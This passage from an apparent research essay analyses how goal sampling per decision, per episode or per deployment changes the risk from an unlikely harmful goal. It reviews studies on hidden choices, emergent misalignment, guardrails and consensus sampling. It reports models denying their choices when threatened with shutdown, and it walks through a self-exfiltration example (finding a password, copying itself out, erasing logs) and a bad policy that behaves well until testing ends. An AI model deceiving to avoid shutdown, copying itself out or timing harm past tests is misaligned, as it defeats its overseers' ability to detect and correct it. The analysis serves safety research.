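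With private notes, the pass rate at Hangman rose to between 76 and 100 per cent. Notes didn't help when the model failed to keep them private, and in the medical exercise Qwen3 32B often revealed the illness in the open conversation. Baldelli and colleagues also tried four existing memory systems that store and retrieve facts from a conversation. These made little or no difference at Hangman, because they can't retrieve a secret that was never mentioned. Keeping all of a model's hidden reasoning worked but used about ten times as much text as the notes.

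Writing the choice down fixes the secret and also makes the game easier for the host. The host only has to compare each question with the note, whereas a host who chooses late has to check every answer against the whole record. In the terms used for goals, the note is a stored draw, and the model that reads it is literally sampling once per episode.

Whether a commercial assistant can keep a hidden record of its choice between replies depends on the product. Many systems delete a model's hidden reasoning after each reply. Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep it by default, and that OpenAI lets developers keep it but doesn't document what its voice product does. Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model writes its choice there. Kocakir and Ugurdag recommend moving the draw out of the model. In a number-guessing game, a separate program would pick the number, score the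 guesses and publish a coded fingerprint of the number before the first guess, so that the user could check at the end that the number had not changed.

A model can also deny a choice it has written down, so a written record does not guarantee consistency. In *Lying to Win* (Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues, 2026), models stated their selected object in every reply. They were then asked, in parallel copies of the conversation, whether it was each of the remaining candidates. With nothing at stake, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B never denied all the candidates. When the instructions threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Gemini denied them all in 27 per cent of games and Qwen in 42 per cent, but GPT-4o still never did.

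### Misbehaviour in some answers but not others

The same question arises for models that behave badly part of the time. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, though usually in only a fraction of its answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models, fine-tuned on medicine, finance and sport respectively. Each model answered 168 questions from outside its training topic eight times, and 27, 35 and 27 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

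A rate of 27 per cent could mean that the model takes on a harmful character in about a quarter of conversations and keeps it. It could also mean that every answer has a separate 27 per cent chance of being harmful, or that some questions nearly always produce harmful answers and others almost never do. Single answers can't distinguish the first two possibilities, just as single moves couldn't identify the sampling rule in the corridor.

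A second question in the same conversation could show whether the model updates on its own first answer or has a separate 27 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer each time. Suppose there are two characters, a malicious one that gives harmful answers 90 per cent of the time and a helpful one that does so 1 per cent of the time. For the overall rate to be 27 per cent, the malicious character must have a starting weight of about 0.29. The table shows how often the second answer would be harmful in each case.

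| First answer | Second answer harmful: two characters | Second answer harmful: separate chances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 88% | 27% |
| Harmless | 5% | 27% |

No published study appears to have measured this turn by turn. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that most research still uses the evaluation method of the original emergent misalignment paper, with a small set of questions. Using a benchmark that separates eight types of misbehaviour, they found that models with similar overall rates can differ greatly in which types they show. This breakdown is more informative than a single rate, but it doesn't show whether a model keeps misbehaving once it has started.

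The most relevant evidence comes from experiments that put harmful answers into a model's input without fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that broad misbehaviour increased when the prompt presented those answers as behaviour to continue, rather than as evidence to consult. A model's own earlier replies are behaviour to continue, so this suggests that a harmful answer early in a conversation would make later ones more likely. However, the effect depended on the model and the content, and the harmful answers came from the researchers rather than the model.

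Other findings count against a single, stable bad character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while identifying as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more varied answers than before when asked the same question repeatedly in the same role. The paper's explanation is that the training can damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, an early answer would be weaker evidence of which character was speaking, and the model would settle on one less firmly. Repeated samples from the same prompt can't confirm this, because each is a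 new draw.

Models that reason before they answer sometimes name the character they are playing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of OpenAI's o3-mini that researchers rewarded for insecure code or incorrect advice. In their reasoning, these models sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to "AntiGPT", whereas the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Once the model has written such a name, it can influence the rest of the reply. It is more likely to affect the next reply too if the system keeps the reasoning.

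## How the choice changes the risk from an unlikely bad goal

A harmful goal can matter even when its weight is far smaller than in those fine-tuned models. Suppose one of an agent's goal hypotheses is harmful, with a weight of 0.01, and each episode has 100 decisions. The policy for the harmful goal does harm at every decision, and the other policies never do. An agent that samples a goal from fixed weights at every decision makes an average of 100 × 0.01 = 1 harmful decision per episode. An agent that samples once per episode makes 100 harmful decisions in an average of one episode out of 100, so it also averages 1 per episode.

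The number of harmful decisions varies much more around that average under per-episode sampling. Its variance is 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99, because every episode contains either none or 100. Under per-decision sampling, the variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99, and 92 per cent of episodes contain two or fewer. However, the probability of at least one harmful decision is higher under per-decision sampling, at 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63, compared with 0.01 under per-episode sampling.

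### One harmful act or several

If a single act is enough to cause harm, such as deleting the only copy of a database, redrawing the goal at every decision is 63 times as dangerous as drawing it once per episode. Other harms take several steps. An agent trying to copy itself to an outside server might have to find a password, open a connection, send the files, start the copy and erase the logs. If five given decisions in a row must all serve the bad goal, an agent that redraws succeeds with probability 0.01^5 = 10^−10, while the probability for one that keeps its draw is 0.01, or 100 million times higher.

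| What the harm requires | Per-decision sampling | Per-episode sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one harmful decision | 63% | 1% |
| Any two | 26% | 1% |
| Any four | 1.8% | 1% |
| Any five | 0.34% | 1% |
| Five in a row, starting anywhere | 1 in 105 million | 1% |
| Five given decisions | 1 in 10 billion | 1% |

Redrawing the goal at every decision protects mostly through limits on when the harmful acts must happen, rather than how many are needed. If the acts can accumulate at any point in the episode, redrawing is still more dangerous than drawing once per episode for a harm that takes four acts, and only slightly safer for one that takes five.

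### What a clean test record shows

If training amounts to drawing one network, the draw lasts for the whole deployment rather than a single episode. With the same weight of 0.01, one training run in 100 produces a network that does harm at every decision in every episode, and the other 99 produce networks that never do harm.

Suppose a developer doesn't know the weight, runs 100 episodes and sees no harm. The table gives the weight at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harm in 100 episodes, which is a usual cut-off for deciding which weights are still plausible.

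| How long a draw lasts | Draws in 100 episodes | Largest plausible weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One decision | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| One episode | 100 | 3% |
| A whole deployment | 1 | 95% |

The limits of 0.03 per cent and 3 per cent both imply that the next episode has at most about a 3 per cent chance of containing any harm. But a harmful episode would probably contain one harmful decision if the goal is sampled at every decision, and 100 if it is sampled once per episode.

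If the goal is drawn once for the whole deployment, the first clean decision already shows that this network has a harmless goal, and the other 9,999 add nothing. None of the 10,000 decisions gives much evidence about the next network the developer trains, even with the same data and method. To bring the limit down to 3 per cent, the developer would have to train and test 100 networks.

### When the assumptions fail

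These figures assume that the draws are independent, that the weight is the same at every decision, and that the bad goal affects behavior immediately. A simple programming error can break independence. If the program reuses one random number for every draw, it picks the same goal every time, so per-decision sampling becomes per-episode sampling.

The bad goal's weight can also vary with the situation. Suppose it is 0.2 at the five decisions that matter and zero at the other 95. The agent still makes one harmful decision per episode on average, but the five-step harm now succeeds with probability 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125, instead of 1 in 10 billion. The probability of at least one harmful decision rises slightly, to 0.67. A user who knew which situations raised the weight could steer the agent into them.

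The third assumption matters most for testing. Suppose the bad goal's policy matches the good policy until decision 100, then does harm. As on the stem of the T-shaped corridor, the weights don't change while the policies agree, so even an agent that counts its own actions as evidence gives the bad goal a weight of 0.01 at decision 100. The risk of a single late act is therefore 0.01 under both rules, whether the agent redraws at that decision or drew once at the start. Any test that stops at decision 99 reveals nothing about this risk under either rule, or for a single network. If the harm instead requires the bad policy's action at each of the last five decisions, its probability is 10^−10 for an agent that redraws from fixed weights and 0.01 for one that keeps its draw or updates on its own actions.

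*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for theories about the world. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, no amount of ordinary data changes the odds between the two theories.

### Requiring plausible policies to agree

One response is not to sample a policy at all, either at every decision or once per episode. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that can ask a human demonstrator what to do. It keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and updates it only on the demonstrator's actions. At each step, it gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model with substantial posterior weight. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder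 is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

In the example, the good and bad policies never agree, so at least one model gives each action a probability of zero, and the imitator asks the demonstrator for help. A well-meaning demonstrator's answer then eliminates the bad model. If the bad model behaves well until decision 100, the imitator acts alone until then and asks for help at that decision. The bad model can't make the imitator do harm as long as the good model stays in the set.

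A model is in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every more probable model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is 0.99, setting α to 0.0099 makes this lower bound 99 per cent. They tested the imitator on a toy travel agency with about half a million possible demonstrators. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 490 times per run, and no client left the agency.

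They also prove that an event the demonstrator would be extremely unlikely to cause stays unlikely under the imitator. The result covers events that take many steps, but the bound is very loose. With the values above, two possible actions and 100 steps, it drops below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator has thousands of zeros after the decimal point, so it is informative mainly about things the demonstrator would never do. Learning can also be slow when many models each agree with the demonstrator until a different late step, because the evidence then eliminates them one at a time.

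The post announcing the paper, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presents the method as a way to limit what a mesa-optimizer (a learned model with its own goal) could accomplish. The method requires keeping many models and their weights. Ordinary training produces a single network, with no other models to compare it with.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar idea to whole outputs. Their algorithm uses per-decision sampling to draw each candidate output from one of several models, then releases it with probability

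(average of the s lowest probabilities the models give it) / (average over all the models)

If at least s models would never produce a certain harmful output, the numerator is zero, so the algorithm never releases that output. After R rejected candidates, it gives no answer. The risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. However, the algorithm often gives no answer when the safe models rarely produce the same outputs. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that also identifies and excludes models that are unsafe for a particular task.

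Kalai and colleagues state that their bounds apply to one prompt at a time and don't cover harms that arise over several interactions. The bounds therefore don't rule out a series of five outputs that are each harmless alone but dangerous together.

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose also works one action at a time. It blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory puts the risk above a threshold. Averaging over theories would be less cautious, since a theory with a weight of 0.01 that predicts certain harm adds only 0.01 to the average risk. In their experiment, an agent made up to 25 pulls on a bandit that could explode. Even a guardrail given the true risks allowed many explosions when the threshold was 0.1, and they calculate that a risk of 0.1 on every pull would end 93 per cent of episodes in an explosion.

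That calculation has the same form as the one for per-decision sampling, and it is correct because each pull is a new chance event under the true theory. It would be wrong if the risk came from doubt about whether a single theory is true. Suppose a theory with a weight of 0.01 predicts that every action in a certain class causes harm. If the first such action is harmless, the theory is false and the rest are safe too, so 100 of them carry a total risk of 0.01, not 0.63. A guardrail that receives only a risk of 0.01 at each step can't distinguish the two cases.

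### When an optimiser uses the mixture

Developers often restrain a reward-seeking agent by penalising it for departing from a trusted policy's action probabilities. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty is not reliable for an advanced agent when a Bayesian prediction of the trusted policy replaces the policy itself.

The running example suggests one way this could happen. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agent's behaviour to the prediction. If an agent follows the bad goal for all 100 decisions and the prediction uses fixed weights, the penalty is 100 × ln(1/0.01), or about 460. If the weights are instead updated using earlier actions as evidence, the penalty is ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6, at the first decision and zero afterwards, so the total is 100 times smaller.

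Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead make a reward-seeking agent wary of unfamiliar plans by having its model allow for very large losses that have never occurred. At random moments, the agent explores by drawing a mentor policy using fixed weights and following it for a set number of steps, which resembles per-episode sampling. They prove that the agent's own reward-seeking policy never triggers a simple kind of event before a mentor has.

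The proof guarantees the agent's safety only if all the mentors are safe. If a bad mentor has a weight of 0.01, the agent will eventually draw it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a stretch that starts at step 10,000 lasts about 150 steps, which is long enough for a harm that takes 100 steps. Once the bad mentor has triggered an event, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same.

### Bounding the chance of a dangerous network

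Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, study a draw that lasts for a whole deployment. Their system estimates how probable statements are, and a guardrail withholds an answer if the system predicts that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much. A network is dangerous if it underestimates harm in a coordinated way, so that too much risk gets past the guardrail. They prove that

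P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest fraction of networks that are dangerous at any level of training error before training starts, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. They argue that C should be small because nothing in training rewards a network for the consequences of its predictions. The argument that R is small applies only to harms that require many coordinated errors.

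Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that must misjudge 100 turns with each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of networks would make any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They give this figure only for a sense of scale, and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

Multiplying the probabilities treats each error as a separate draw, but a single network makes all 10,000 judgements. Suppose the 1 per cent of networks that misjudge one turn do so because they rate every friendly reply as safe. The same networks might then misjudge every turn, and the share that do so would be close to 0.01. We can't use the theorem to tell which figure is nearer the truth, because neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice.

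Bengio and colleagues suggest training networks from many independent starting points and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare, but finding none would not prove it. This test suits a goal that is drawn once and kept for a whole deployment, because it samples networks instead of episodes.

### Consistent and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They run a fixed model on the same task, usually at least 30 times, and split its error into bias, the error of its average behaviour, and variance, the scatter around that average. They call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". For models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, this share was higher on tasks where the models reasoned longer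 or took more actions.

The measure does not distinguish an agent that redraws its goal at every decision from one that keeps the same goal for the whole episode. The table applies the measure to the number of harmful decisions per episode, where the ideal is zero.

| How long a draw lasts | Bias squared | Variance | Share from variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One decision | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
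| One episode | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| Whole deployment, bad network | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |

The agent that pursues one goal throughout each episode is scored as the most erratic. If we instead score each decision separately, much as Hägele and colleagues scored each unit test in coding tasks, both sampling rules get 99 per cent, because they give any single decision the same probabilities.

In a comment on the critical post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The team had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are correlated, which is how the two rules differ. Another reply from the team argued that a high share of variance would suggest that a model's unintended goals are not consistent across instances or over time. The middle row of the table is a counterexample to the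 claim about time.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link between longer reasoning and higher variance. The Anthropic researchers had tried to control for difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The critique argues that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one, so the extra variance may come from the questions and not the models.

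Other work finds errors that repeat from run to run. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), coding agents attempted 50 tasks several times each. GPT-5 was consistently wrong on 19 tasks and Llama 4 on 33, and on such tasks the agents tended to converge on the same wrong fix. These errors suggest a cause fixed in the network or the task rather than a goal drawn for each run.

*MortarBench* (2026), a test of mortgage processing, gives models two versions of each question. Models were 3 to 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong if they got the other wrong. The paper attributes most errors to consistent false beliefs, but differences in difficulty between questions could produce the same pattern. If a model with no false beliefs guessed on a tenth of the questions, got half of those wrong, and made random errors on 1 per cent of the rest, it would be about 12 times as likely to get one version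 wrong if it got the other wrong.
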